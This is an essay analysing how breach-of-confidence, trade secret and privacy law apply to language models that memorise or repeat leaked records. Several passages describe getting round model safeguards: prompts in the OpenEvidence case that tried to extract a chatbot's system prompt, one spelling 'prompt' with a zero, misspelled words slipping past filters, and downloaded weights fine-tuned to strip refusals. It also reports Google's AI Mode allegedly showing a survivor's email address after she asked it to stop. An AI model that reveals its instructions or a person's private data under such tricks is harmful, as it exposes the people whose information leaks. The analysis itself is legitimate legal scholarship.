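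In *Vestergaard Frandsen A/S v Bestnet Europe Limited* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that Trine Sig was not liable for breach of confidence. She had never learned her former employer's secret manufacturing techniques, and until some point during the litigation she didn't know that anyone was misusing them. Sig and a colleague had left Vestergaard, a maker of long-lasting insecticidal mosquito nets, to set up a competing business. A consultant who had helped develop the techniques used them in the new company's nets. The consultant, the colleague and the companies were all liable.

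The court said a claim for breach of confidence is based ultimately on conscience. A recipient's conscience is affected if she has information that she knows or has agreed is confidential, or if she takes part in something she knows involves the misuse of confidential information. Vestergaard argued that Sig had been wilfully blind, but that required a finding of dishonesty, which the trial judge had not made. It wasn't enough that she had taken a risk. The court was also concerned about competition, since former employees might not dare to start honest businesses if they were liable for secrets they knew nothing about.

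A developer's staff are in some ways like Sig. They have built a business on material that other people supplied, and nobody has read its trillions of tokens closely enough to know which secrets it contains. But Sig never had the techniques, while the developer has the process specification, stored in weights that it owns and sells access to. *Vestergaard* doesn't settle whether a company "has" information that none of its employees has ever seen. If a company does have such information, its ignorance still matters, but only until somebody tells it about the secret.

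Developers know that text from the web includes leaked files, but under the reasoning in *Vestergaard*, that general knowledge probably doesn't count as notice. A duty of confidentiality attaches to particular information, and knowing that some unidentified documents among billions are confidential is closer to taking a risk than to knowing that a particular patient's record is among them. The general knowledge may still create a different duty to take reasonable precautions, just as a restaurant has to check its food for contamination before it knows that any particular dish is bad. A developer that never looks for hacked medical files in its data is careless even if it hasn't yet breached anyone's confidence.

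### When disclosure wrongs someone

An act can harm people without wronging them, as when a rival of the manufacturer invents a better way to harden metal. Megarry included detriment in his test but was not sure it was always needed. He imagined a case where the disclosed information reflects rather well on the claimant but badly on a friend or relation whom the claimant wants to protect. The clinic patient could be in that position if his record mentions his brother's epilepsy. He has good reason to object on his brother's behalf even if he no longer minds who knows about his own epilepsy.

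Lord Goff thought there was a public interest in protecting private citizens' confidences as such. A government that wants to stop a disclosure must also prove that it would damage the public interest, because people in a free society should be able to examine and criticise what their government does. So a ministry whose embarrassing but harmless memo ended up in a model's weights would have a much weaker complaint than the patient, although both documents might be marked confidential.

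It is also easier to see why disclosing a secret is wrong than to say how someone who has learned it may use it. Megarry wondered how a company could keep working on an engine after learning in confidence that a component should be made of aluminium, not steel. The company might have discovered this for itself within a week or a year. It could hire somebody else to make the discovery again without mentioning aluminium to them, but he found that "artificial in the extreme". It could also abandon the whole field until someone published the idea, but he thought that scarcely more reasonable. He concluded, with some hesitation, that in commerce the duty was more likely to be not to use the information without paying for it. Outside commerce, he thought it might be stricter.

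Language models make this problem worse. Suppose a competitor asks a model why its metal parts keep cracking, and the model recommends a hardening temperature that it learned from the leaked specification. The model has quoted nothing, and neither the competitor nor the developer can tell whether the advice came from the leak, from published handbooks or from both. A developer could try to meet a duty not to recite the specification, but a duty never to benefit from it in any way is close to what Megarry thought nobody could reasonably be expected to perform. For commercial secrets, his idea of payment is a sensible substitute, but it doesn't help the patient, whose diagnosis isn't for sale.

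### Secrets received by accident

*The Sunday Times* knew where its extracts came from. Innocent recipients learn only later that they have somebody's secret, and trade secret statutes deal with them more explicitly than English case law does.

Under US federal law, a person can misappropriate a trade secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it (United States Code, *§1839. Definitions*, 2021). Acquisition counts only if the person knows or has reason to know that someone obtained the secret by improper means, such as theft or a breach of a duty of secrecy. Whether disclosure or use counts depends on what the person knew or had reason to know at the time. So if a firm buys a process specification in good faith and learns a year later that an employee leaked it, its good faith protects what it did before then, but it may not pass the specification on afterward.

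A different rule covers secrets learned by accident or mistake. The recipient is liable if it knew or had reason to know that the information was secret, and that it had received it by accident or mistake, "before a material change of the position". The definition doesn't explain this phrase, but it might cover a firm that receives a misaddressed specification, takes it for a sales brochure and builds a factory around it. A warning after that would come too late to make the firm liable. This is an exception to the premise that innocent receipt never gives permission, and the reason for it is fairness to someone who has already relied on the information.

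The rule that would cover a model depends on how the specification got out. If an employee leaked it, the developer's knowledge at the time of each disclosure would be decisive, and no change of position would help. If the manufacturer put it on a public web page by mistake, the developer could argue that it had changed its position by spending heavily on training before it learned of the mistake. This argument would be weak if the developer could block the passage at little cost, because the money spent on training would not be wasted.

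The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) also applies a knowledge test at each stage. Under Article 4, acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret is unlawful if the person knew at the time, or ought to have known, that it came directly or indirectly from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. The word "indirectly" matters for models because a leaked file may pass through several websites before a developer copies it. But this rule applies only if someone earlier in the chain acted unlawfully. A manufacturer that published its own specification by mistake would need another argument, for example that the developer acquired it in a way contrary to honest commercial practices. British claimants still use Article 4 alongside the older law of breach of confidence, as a company did when it sued a competitor in the High Court case *EMJ Plastics Limited v Mekina Industries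 Limited* (2026).

### What the court decided in xAI v. OpenAI

A recent American case seems at first to favour innocent recipients. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets through former xAI employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported her finding that xAI had pointed to eight departing employees but to no misconduct by OpenAI. On 15 June she dismissed the amended complaint for good in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*.

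The case was about a recruitment presentation, not training data. Li, an xAI engineer who worked on training methods for the company's Grok 4 model, presented his work while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that the slides contained several trade secrets and that the first page was marked "confidential material". The judge held that xAI still had not alleged enough to infer that OpenAI knew or should have known it was hearing trade secrets. Li might have used the slides as notes without showing the first page. The interviewers might have thought the label referred to his agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment confidential, or taken the contents for sensitive company information that fell short of a trade secret.

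The judge added that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI had known. Li's presentation could at most have meant that OpenAI acquired the secrets, and acquisition under the federal statute requires active conduct, not just receiving or possessing a secret.

Developers of language models can take only limited comfort from this order. A web crawler actively copies pages, unlike someone who listens to what a candidate chooses to say, but it isn't looking for any particular secret. A California decision that the judge quoted describes acquisition as conduct aimed at obtaining the secret, so a court could go either way on whether crawling is acquisition. More importantly, the order says that passive receipt is not acquisition, but it doesn't address a recipient who goes on to disclose the secret, as a model does when it gives the hardening temperatures to a user. The developer's best defence would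 then be that it had no reason to know what the temperatures were, rather than that it received them passively.

Proving that a developer used a secret would be a separate problem. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that if the suit had survived, xAI would have had to show that a particular stolen file or method had shaped something inside a frontier model. A model's output is much better evidence of use when it repeats secret material word for word than when it gives good engineering advice.

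### What lawyers owe clients and strangers

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most US states base their own rules for lawyers, treat people who confide in a lawyer very differently from people whose papers reach the lawyer by mistake.

Rule 1.6, reproduced in Criminal Defense Wiki's *American Bar Association Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2010), forbids a lawyer to reveal information relating to a client's representation unless the client gives informed consent, the work implicitly requires disclosure or an exception applies. An official comment quoted by HWG (2022) extends the duty to all such information, whatever its source, not just what the client said in confidence. The duty covers even generally known information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*. A lawyer may therefore have to withhold information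 that Lord Goff would have let anyone repeat. The preamble, reprinted in Reed Smith's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), justifies the duty on the ground that people are more likely to seek legal advice, and so to obey the law, when they know their communications will stay private.

Suppose a lawyer receives an email that the other side's lawyer sent to the wrong address. The American Bar Association's *Rule 4.4* requires a lawyer who receives a document, and knows or reasonably should know that it was sent inadvertently, to promptly notify the sender. It requires nothing else. The Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* use the same wording, and their comments explain that other law determines whether the lawyer must also return or delete the document. The rule is narrow partly because other rules also apply, so its silence on publication doesn't mean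 the lawyer may post the email online.

The District of Columbia is stricter. Under the D.C. Bar's *Rule 4.4*, a lawyer who realises that a document was sent by mistake must stop reading, notify the sender and follow the sender's instructions about returning or destroying it. But under a comment to the same rule, an opposing lawyer who reads the papers in good faith before learning of the mistake commits no ethical violation by keeping and using them, which seems to contradict the argument from innocent receipt.

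Reading first probably makes such a difference because the lawyer has a client, who would suffer if the lawyer had to ignore a helpful document that the other side carelessly disclosed. Someone who picks up a diary in the street has no such competing duty, and a chatbot's user has no claim to a stranger's diagnosis comparable to a client's claim to a lawyer's best efforts. The comment also shouldn't be read as covering publication, since using a document in a lawsuit is very different from making it public. Neither set of rules settles what a lawyer should do with papers that someone may have stolen, which is the clinic patient's situation.

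The duty to notify is still worth borrowing. A developer that finds a hacked clinic's files in its training data can tell the clinic. Otherwise a patient has little chance of learning that a model may have memorized his record, and he can't object to a disclosure he doesn't know about.

### What could count as notice to a model

A passer-by who picks up a diary sees its cover and where it was lying, but a model gets much less context. Before training, engineers usually strip a page down to its text, removing the web address and layout, then cut the text into pieces and mix them with billions of others. The weights may end up holding the hardening temperatures without any trace of their source.

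Megarry's test can be adapted to AI models by asking whether a reasonable reader would realise that the text was restricted, given only the text, the model's general knowledge and what the user has said. Applying this version doesn't require deciding whether a model has a conscience or really knows things. Developers can train a model to make this judgement, but the test leaves open who is answerable when the model gets it wrong.

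A "confidential" marking is the most obvious sign, but it is less reliable than it looks. Many companies add a confidentiality notice to every email. Old documents keep their markings after a court or the owner has published them. A marking on the first page of the process specification may end up in a different piece of training text from the temperatures on the ninth. The US District Court for the Northern District of California compared Li's slides with a report in an earlier case, *Genentech v. JHL Biotech*. The report's cover carried the company's name, the word "confidential" and the words "Internal Only", and someone had told the recipient not to show it to others. Those details identify whose secret it is and who may see it, so a model that recalls such a heading together with the temperatures has much better notice than one that recalls the word "confidential" alone. The absence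 of a marking proves very little, because people rarely mark private documents such as diaries.

The form of the text is often a better guide. A named man's date of birth, followed by his diagnosis, his dose and his doctor's remarks, is recognizable as a medical record even without a heading. It could be an invented case in a textbook or notes the patient published himself, but a model that has read many textbooks should often be able to tell the difference. The process specification is harder to recognize as confidential, because published engineering handbooks are also full of temperatures and timings. The phone number is hardest, because any notice has to come from the words around the digits.

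The user's own words may alert the model that information is confidential. Someone who asks for a company's phone number gives the model no reason for suspicion, but someone who asks for "the settings from the file that leaked from the factory" has told the model what it would be disclosing. Although the user could be wrong or lying, a reasonable person who heard that request would at least hesitate.

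A request from the person concerned is the clearest notice. In the High Court's *HRH Prince of Wales v Associated Newspapers* (2006), the prince's side contended that it had told the newspaper before publication that his journals were private and confidential. The same step would put a developer on notice about the choir member's number, the one case where the text itself reveals almost nothing. The developer would then no longer resemble Sig, who was honestly unaware of what others had done, because it would know about a particular number and a particular person.

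To ask that her number be kept private, the woman has to know that the model gives it out, and she has to reveal it again in her complaint. Someone then has to check that the number is hers. A request also doesn't prove that the person is entitled to what they ask for, since a politician could claim that an embarrassing but public court record was confidential. If the woman tells the chatbot to stop, the model can take that into account for the rest of the conversation, but its weights stay the same, and the next user's conversation starts with no record of what she said. Notifying the model is therefore much less useful than notifying the developer, unless the developer has arranged for such complaints to reach its staff.

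The developer may also have known the source from the start. Its crawler needed a page's web address to copy it, even if the training text no longer includes the address. If the address belongs to a site that distributes hacked files, or if an engineer downloaded a collection whose name refers to the breach, the developer has notice before training begins, and deleting the addresses afterwards doesn't undo that. A developer that deleted them so that nobody could find out what it had copied would be closing its eyes to the obvious in Lord Goff's sense, whereas deleting them because they make poor training text is ordinary engineering. Keeping a separate record of each document's source would let the developer act on what it learns later, such as a clinic's announcement that hackers have posted its files. Without such a record, the developer could have every reason to know that a patient's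 file was confidential, while the model that recites it would have only the text to judge from.

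## Whether the duty falls on the model, its developer or its user

If the clinic patient's diagnosis gets out, the developer, the model and the user who asked for it may all have helped to cause the leak, but that doesn't settle which of them wronged him. Who should apologise, who should pay compensation and who has to change something all depend on who wronged him.

### Owing something to a particular person

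A directed duty is one that one party owes to another. In *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, Jonker (2020) gives the example of someone who promises to help Stephanie move house and then stays at home. That person has done wrong, and has also wronged Stephanie. Someone who burns down Stephanie's house also wrongs her, even if she is a stranger. But a person who cuts down a redwood just for fun may break a duty that is not owed to anyone in particular.

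The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld paired duties of this kind with claims. In his scheme they are the same relation described from opposite ends:

The patient has a claim against the developer that it not disclose his record if and only if the developer owes him a duty not to disclose it.

"The patient has a right to confidentiality" is incomplete without saying whom the right is against. The patient can have separate claims against the clinic, the developer and a user. If a party owes him no duty of confidentiality, Hohfeld would say that it has a privilege to disclose the record, meaning only that the patient has no claim against its doing so.

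If the developer had only a general reason to avoid harm, it could weigh the patient's distress against benefits to other people, and a large donation to an epilepsy charity might more than make up for exposing him. If it owes him silence, the donation doesn't make amends to him. Jonker argues that the practical difference lies in what happens after a breach, when the person wronged is the one who should receive an apology and redress, and the one who can forgive. Other people may still object on that person's behalf, which Jonker thinks is particularly valuable when a victim is too timid or too unaware to object. Most people whose records end up in a model don't know it.

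### Three views of who owes it

One view is that the model owes nothing, and the developer owes third parties a model that behaves well. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that an agent is morally responsible only if it can commit itself, can regard its actions as its own, and has thoughts that are about things in their own right, not just because people interpret them that way. In Keshet's view, picking a token at random from a model's probabilities isn't a choice. If Keshet is right, a model that writes "I will keep this confidential" has not promised anything.

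The law does not currently place the duty on the model. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI as property with no rights or duties, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that no AI system has yet received legal personhood. Courts trace what a system does back to a person or company. If the duty fell on the model, a company could also use it as a scapegoat. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), Air Canada tried to avoid liability by suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this.

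Others think the model itself can bear the duty. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a family of views on which a sufficiently complex system could have everything moral agency requires, including rationality and normative judgement. The best argument for applying this to confidences is that a model can respond to the relevant reasons. It can recognise an unlabelled medical record and decline to repeat it because the patient wouldn't want strangers to read it. If it then learns that the patient published the record himself, it can change its answer. We would say a receptionist who did this was acting for reasons, and it isn't obvious what more a model would need. Sceptics reply that a model acts only in accordance with reasons, not for them, because it lacks consciousness or moral understanding.

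That dispute won't be settled soon, but Jonker's account suggests a different difficulty. A model can write the patient an apology, but it has no money to compensate him, and unless somebody retrains it or gives it a record of the complaint, it may disclose his diagnosis again in the next conversation. The model may still owe him something, since a person with no money and a poor memory can wrong people too. But if only the model had a duty, the patient would get very little from it.

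Talk of a model's duties can also be shorthand for a standard of conduct. A chess move can break the rules whether or not the computer that made it understands chess. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, whose actions will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever the agents' legal status.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues make the most developed proposal of this kind in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want the law to treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties and can take actions that the law attributes to them, but needn't have any rights. The law already separates rights from duties in the case of young children, who have rights but few duties. One objection is that AI is a tool, and after a stabbing we blame the stabber, not the knife. They answer that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and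 could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is more than shorthand, because it would impose legal duties directly on AI agents. But it doesn't depend on whether those agents have minds, and it leaves developers and users accountable. They worry that a company could otherwise give a job to an AI to escape the duties a human employee would have. They also quote a draft European code of practice that counts disregard for "the legally protected interests of affected persons" as a form of lawlessness in a model. That wording is broad enough to cover the patient, who never used the model.

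Setting a standard doesn't guarantee compliance. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that we can't expect to make unlawful conduct technically infeasible, because nobody can reduce a trained network's behaviour to fixed rules as they could with ordinary software.

### When the model discloses a record unprompted

A student who asks a model for a sample referral letter does nothing wrong by asking, even if the model reproduces a real one, with a patient's name and diagnosis.

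On the view that only the developer can owe the patient anything, the developer wronged him if it had notice of the record or was careless. If it took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody in this exchange wronged him, though he was certainly harmed. We accept the same conclusion, unsatisfying as it sounds, when a pipe bursts in a well-maintained building and ruins a tenant's furniture. The developer loses this excuse once it learns of the disclosure.

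If the model can bear the duty, and the text gave it enough notice that the information was confidential, the model wronged the third party. The third party can then blame the model even when the developer was careful, but still has to seek any remedy from the developer.

On the standard-of-conduct view, the output was a breach, but responsibility for it still has to be divided among the people involved. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report two suggestions in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. One would count an AI's behaviour as unreasonable if the AI causes injury more often than humans and AIs together do in the same activity. The other would examine both the AI and its developer, and demand less of the developer the more reasonably the AI behaved.

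Comparing injury rates is a sensible way to regulate products but a poor test of whether someone has wronged a patient. If hospital clerks and AI systems together wrongly disclose five records per 100,000 requests, and a given model discloses one, that model is better than average. The patient whose record it disclosed can still object that a company held a stolen copy of his file.

The workshop's participants also overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty that a trustee or a lawyer has. These duties would normally protect the model's users, and the patient isn't one. A chatbot could be loyal to its users and still betray him unless its duties extended to a much wider group, as some participants suggested.

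### When a user tricks the model

A user who tricks a model into disclosing the patient's diagnosis wrongs the patient on all three views, because the user knows whose information it is and is trying to get around the patient's wish to restrict it. How much of the blame the developer and model share depends partly on the trick. A user who pretends convincingly to be the patient's doctor might also fool a careful receptionist, which would partly excuse a model that could bear the duty. A disclosure that somebody obtained by misspelling a forbidden word is harder to excuse, because the developer's safeguard was badly made.

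*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* raised the question of whether prompting a chatbot can itself be an unlawful way to get a secret. OpenEvidence runs a medical chatbot for doctors. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (February 2025) accused its competitor Pathway and Pathway's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, of trying to extract the chatbot's system prompt, the kind of instructions that Weiss had asked Claude for. Some of the messages began with a genuine medical question, such as one about a drug's side effects, and then asked for the instructions. One spelled "prompt" with a zero. OpenEvidence also alleged that Mullie, who lives in Montreal, had registered with the professional identification number of someone in Florida.

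OpenEvidence accepted that companies may test each other's chatbots, which it compared to a soda maker buying and tasting a competitor's drink. It compared Mullie's prompts to sneaking into the competitor's premises, or impersonating a trusted colleague, to get the recipe.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) replied that the case concerned a single 15-minute chat on a public platform, and that the chatbot had answered with variations on "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence." Pathway argued that the statute doesn't prohibit unsuccessful attempts and that OpenEvidence had not identified what was secret about its prompt. Pathway added that Mullie had used his real name, and that OpenEvidence's own staff had registered on Pathway's service with invalid numbers.

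The lawyers Jennifer Kenedy and Jorden Rutledge note in a Law Bulletin Media (2025) article that people may take a machine apart to learn how it works but may not break in and steal the blueprints. They say it is unclear which of these prompting resembles. A court has held that breaching a website's terms of service doesn't turn lawful reverse engineering into improper means. But the federal statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means, which could cover using a false identity. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) adds that trade secret law doesn't protect information that others can readily ascertain, and that a chatbot may give proprietary information to any user who asks for it.

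No court answered the question. OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 after another defendant, Doximity, bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in its separate suit against Doximity. But Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* explains that OpenEvidence withdrew its trade secret claims in that suit when the defendants moved to dismiss them, while its breach of contract claims survived a later motion. Hughes (2026) reported on 20 October in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* that the two companies had settled.

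OpenEvidence was protecting its own secret on its own service. The manufacturer whose process specification leaked is worse off in that it has no contract with the chatbot's users and probably couldn't enforce the developer's terms against them. But it is better off in that a competitor that asks a chatbot for the leaked hardening temperatures isn't taking apart a product the manufacturer sold. And if the competitor knows that an employee leaked them, the manufacturer can point to the leak as the improper means, so it may not matter whether the prompting was improper too.

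### When the developer has published the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their computer. The developer can release a corrected version later, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. A filter on the developer's website doesn't apply to those copies, and anyone who has one can fine-tune it to remove its refusals.

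Suppose a downloaded copy gives out the patient's diagnosis a year after publication. The developer can't have a duty to change a file it no longer controls. But Lord Goff's nightwatchman may still have to pay for the building he burned down, even though he no longer has to guard it. Similarly, if the developer published the weights with notice of the record, or without reasonable checks, it wronged the patient and still owes him whatever repair is possible, such as warning the companies that host the model, issuing a corrected version and compensating him. If it was careful and learned of the record only later, it may not owe compensation, but it can still send the warning with little effort.

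A company that offers the downloaded model to the public is in much the same position as the developer. It can add a filter, retrain its copy or stop offering it, and once the patient complains, it has notice of the problem. A person who runs a copy at home to look up the patient wrongs him directly.

The view that models bear duties is least convincing here. There may be thousands of copies, and anyone can retrain one to stop declining. If a user removes the refusals and then asks for the diagnosis, it would be strange to blame the altered copy rather than the person who altered it. The standard-of-conduct view fits this case better because every copy's output can breach the same standard, but the standard doesn't identify who must act. Identifying who must act could be even harder if a copy runs without a human operator. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument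 that existing US company law could let an autonomous system direct a company. The patient could then sue the company, but there might be no human who could put things right.

### What to train on any of these views

All three views support training a model not to volunteer a record like the patient's or give it to a stranger who asks. Depending on the view, this training is how the developer meets its duty, how the model meets its duty, or what the standard requires. All three also support training the model to respond to the purpose of a request rather than its wording, because a model that withholds the diagnosis but reveals it when someone misspells "diagnosis" fails the patient no matter who owes him confidentiality.

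Under all of these views, the developer must do more than train the model to behave well. Even if a model had duties of its own, the developer would still have to protect confidential records, just as a clinic with conscientious staff must still secure its files. The developer should therefore look for confidential records before training, and search more thoroughly if it intends to publish the weights, because it won't be able to correct the copies. It should also train the model to direct people who report a leak to someone who can act on it.

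The views differ on how the model should describe its own part in a disclosure. If models can owe duties, a model that has disclosed the patient's diagnosis might properly apologise on its own behalf. If Keshet is right, that apology would mislead the patient about who is answerable to him. A developer can avoid taking sides by training the model to say that the text looks like someone's medical record and that the model won't repeat it.

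## Whether publication ends the duty

In all three invented cases, the information was online before a model learned it. The choir published the woman's phone number, hackers posted the patient's record, and the process specification leaked. A developer could therefore argue that its model does nothing wrong by repeating what anyone can find. The argument has three premises:

1. Anyone can already find the information.
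2. Repeating information that anyone can find adds no harm.
3. When repetition adds no harm, nobody retains a claim against it.

The argument that publication ends the duty has some merit. If a duty of confidentiality survived every publication, a politician could demand silence about a widely reported scandal, and a model that complied would be useless for discussing the news. But OpenAI's rules for its models reject the argument for private or sensitive information, and each premise can be false independently.

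Information that anyone can find may still be read by very few people. Suppose 1,000 people are curious about the clinic patient. Five of them would spend an evening searching obscure forums for his file, and 600 would ask a chatbot if they expected an answer. All 1,000 could have found the record, but the chatbot raises the number who read it from five to about 600. If the forum later closes, a model trained before then may also be the only place where a stranger can still get the record.

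The third premise is mistaken because people can be wronged without being harmed. If everyone on a bus has already read a stolen diary, reading it aloud tells them nothing new, but its owner could still reasonably object. Megarry allowed for such cases when he doubted that a claimant must always show detriment.

### The Epstein survivors' suit

Survivors of sexual abuse by the financier Jeffrey Epstein are now contesting a version of this argument in a California federal court. In November 2025 Congress passed a law requiring the government to release its unclassified files on Epstein, with an exception for victims' personal information. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jane Doe 1 v. United States of America*, the Justice Department then published millions of pages, some of which still contained survivors' details. About 100 people were affected, and the details allegedly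 included names, phone numbers, email addresses, occupations and photographs.

The department blamed human and technical errors, and by 5 February 2026 it had withdrawn at least 9,500 documents. On 26 March a survivor using the name Jane Doe 1 sued the government and Google. Her complaint, Erickson Kramer Osborne's *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Damages* (2026), alleges that some of the department's redactions were black boxes with the text still underneath.

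Her complaint against Google concerns what happened after the withdrawal. Someone asked AI Mode, Google's conversational search tool, whether her name appeared in the files. It allegedly answered yes and displayed her full email address as a link that anyone could click to write to her. Her lawyers say that they and she notified Google several times in February and March, giving specific web addresses, and that AI Mode was still producing such answers weeks after her first request. They also say that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity gave no information about victims in similar tests.

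On 8 June four more survivors joined the suit, and the plaintiffs added xAI as a defendant. They accuse both companies of invasion of privacy, negligence, negligent infliction of emotional distress and unfair competition, all under California law. They are suing the government under the Privacy Act of 1974 and must show that the violation was intentional or willful.

In August, all three defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional* reported the DOJ's argument that the disclosure wasn't willful. That argument answers the Privacy Act claim, but a government clerk's honest mistake in January can't explain why a company kept showing someone's email address in March after she had asked it to stop.

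The court has not decided whether the claims against the companies are sound. On 13 November the survivors filed a second amended complaint, and Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi denied the companies' motion as moot, leaving them free to file another. On 26 November IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed* (2026) reported that a federal judge had let the Privacy Act claim against the Justice Department go forward. Such a ruling doesn't decide whether the department acted willfully or whether Google or xAI wronged anyone.

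The original complaint describes answers based on search results rather than on what a model remembered from training. AI Mode splits a question into parts, runs many searches and writes a single answer from the results, so Google could presumably stop these answers by blocking certain pages or queries, without retraining a model.

If the allegations are true, AI Mode gave the survivor's email address to people who wouldn't have searched the released emails for it. Whoever asked the question already had her name, and the answer itself mentioned Jmail, a searchable database of those emails, so Google could say that a determined person would have found everything there. Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data* quotes the allegation that Google's tools "project it to a vastly larger audience" than the government site could. The size of that audience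 will be difficult to prove, since a survivor who gets a threatening email usually can't tell where the sender found her address.

The survivors' lawyers also have to deal with Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Gizmodo's *Epstein Victims Sue Google, Claim AI Mode Exposed Personal Information* covers their argument that AI Mode is "not a neutral search index" and generates its own content. If a court agrees, Google would find it harder to claim that it merely pointed to what others had published.

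### A name left in a pressroom

The precedent most helpful to Google also began with a mistake by officials. In 1983 a woman whom the courts called B.J.F. told a Florida sheriff's department that a stranger had robbed and sexually assaulted her. The department left a report with her full name in its pressroom. A trainee at the *Florida Star* copied it, and the newspaper printed her name against its own policy. A man then phoned her mother and threatened to rape B.J.F. again. A jury awarded her $100,000.

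In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the US Supreme Court overturned the award by six votes to three. It held that when a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, a state may punish publication only to further an interest "of the highest order". The majority reasoned that the government can protect victims by guarding its own files, that punishing a newspaper for repeating what the government has released does little to protect privacy, and that newspapers would become timid if they had to check whether each official release was lawful.

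Timing distinguishes the survivors' case from the *Star*'s better than notice does. The *Star* printed a name that the sheriff's department was still making available, whereas Google allegedly went on showing information that the Justice Department had withdrawn. The *Star* had notice too, since signs in the pressroom said that the names of rape victims were not public record, and its trainee admitted knowing that she wasn't supposed to copy the name. The worry about timidity is also weaker when a company has received a request about one person's email address and can review that request. The court declined to hold that truthful publication is always protected.

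The decision has limited bearing on the ethical question. The court decided what a state may punish, and people can wrong someone by publishing something they have a legal right to publish. The newspaper's own policy suggests that its editors already thought so.

### Scattered records in one place

Three months earlier, the same court had accepted that public information can still be private. In *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists wanted the FBI's record of arrests, charges and convictions for Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts with a corrupt congressman's help. Much of what such a record contains is open to the public in courthouses and police stations, but the court held that releasing the compiled record would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Justice Stevens saw "a vast difference" between papers somebody might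 find by searching archives across the country and a computerised summary held in one place.

This doesn't contradict *Florida Star*, because the court was interpreting the Freedom of Information Act. It decided what the government has to hand over, not what a newspaper may print once it has the information. The journalists could still visit the courthouses. But the court treated the effort of finding information as a real protection, which undermines the first premise of the "already public" argument. European law relies on a similar idea when it lets people ask search engines to drop certain results for their names.

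A chatbot does the searching for whoever asks. Suppose a woman's phone number is on her choir's page, her street is in a planning application, and her working hours are on her employer's website. Each page is fairly harmless by itself. If the chatbot puts all three into one answer, a stalker learns when she is likely to be walking home and how to call her. Somebody could have assembled this by hand, but most people who might misuse it wouldn't have bothered.

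However, users often have a legitimate need for compiled public information. When a journalist collects a company's safety violations from twenty local courts, the collection is valuable because the records were scattered. *Reporters Committee* supports caution about compiling private individuals' details, but it would be a poor reason for a model to refuse to summarise the public record of a company or a minister.

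### When repetition intrudes again

English courts have gone further. In January 2016 a man in the entertainment business, whom the courts called PJS, obtained an injunction to stop *The Sun on Sunday* from reporting his extramarital sexual encounters. In April an American magazine named him, and the story spread online. The Court of Appeal decided that the injunction no longer served any purpose. In *PJS v News Group Newspapers* (2016), the UK Supreme Court voted four to one to restore it until trial.

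The result differs from *Spycatcher*, where foreign publication ended the case for an injunction, because the government had been protecting secrets, while PJS was protecting his private life. Lord Neuberger thought PJS would have had substantial difficulty if his case had depended on secrecy alone. But a privacy claim also protects people from intrusion, and coverage in British newspapers would have intruded on him, his spouse and their two young children even if many readers already knew the story. The majority expected such coverage to be much more distressing than the existing material online.

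Lord Toulson, who dissented, thought the story had become so widely available that its confidentiality was an illusion. He had a point about futility, because courts risk looking foolish when they forbid people to repeat what everybody knows. A model would also look foolish if it falsely denied having information about a famous scandal.

*PJS* shows why the second premise can be false even when information is easy to find. It is less clear how far the case extends to chatbots. The majority was worried about intense newspaper coverage, and an answer that one user reads in private is more like the online material that was already available. But that user may be the person whose knowledge would do the most harm. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant and learns that he has epilepsy may reject him for it, even though nobody else sees the answer.

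### When a leak destroys a trade secret

Trade secret law protects a manufacturer's advantage over competitors who don't know the secret, rather than its privacy, so the protection ends once they know it. Under the US federal definition, information can be a trade secret only if the people who could profit from it don't already know it and couldn't readily find it out by proper means. If every specialist in metal hardening knows the temperatures in the process specification, they are no longer secret, even if the general public has never heard of them. But the temperatures may well still be secret if the file appears for a weekend on a forum for guitar players.

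A California appeals court applied this distinction in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004). A film industry group wanted to stop Andrew Bunner from posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs and, the group said, contained its trade secrets. The court held that a secret can survive online publication that is "sufficiently obscure or transient", provided the relevant people don't come to know it. But DeCSS had spread quickly and widely before the group asked for an injunction, so on the evidence there was probably no secret left to protect.

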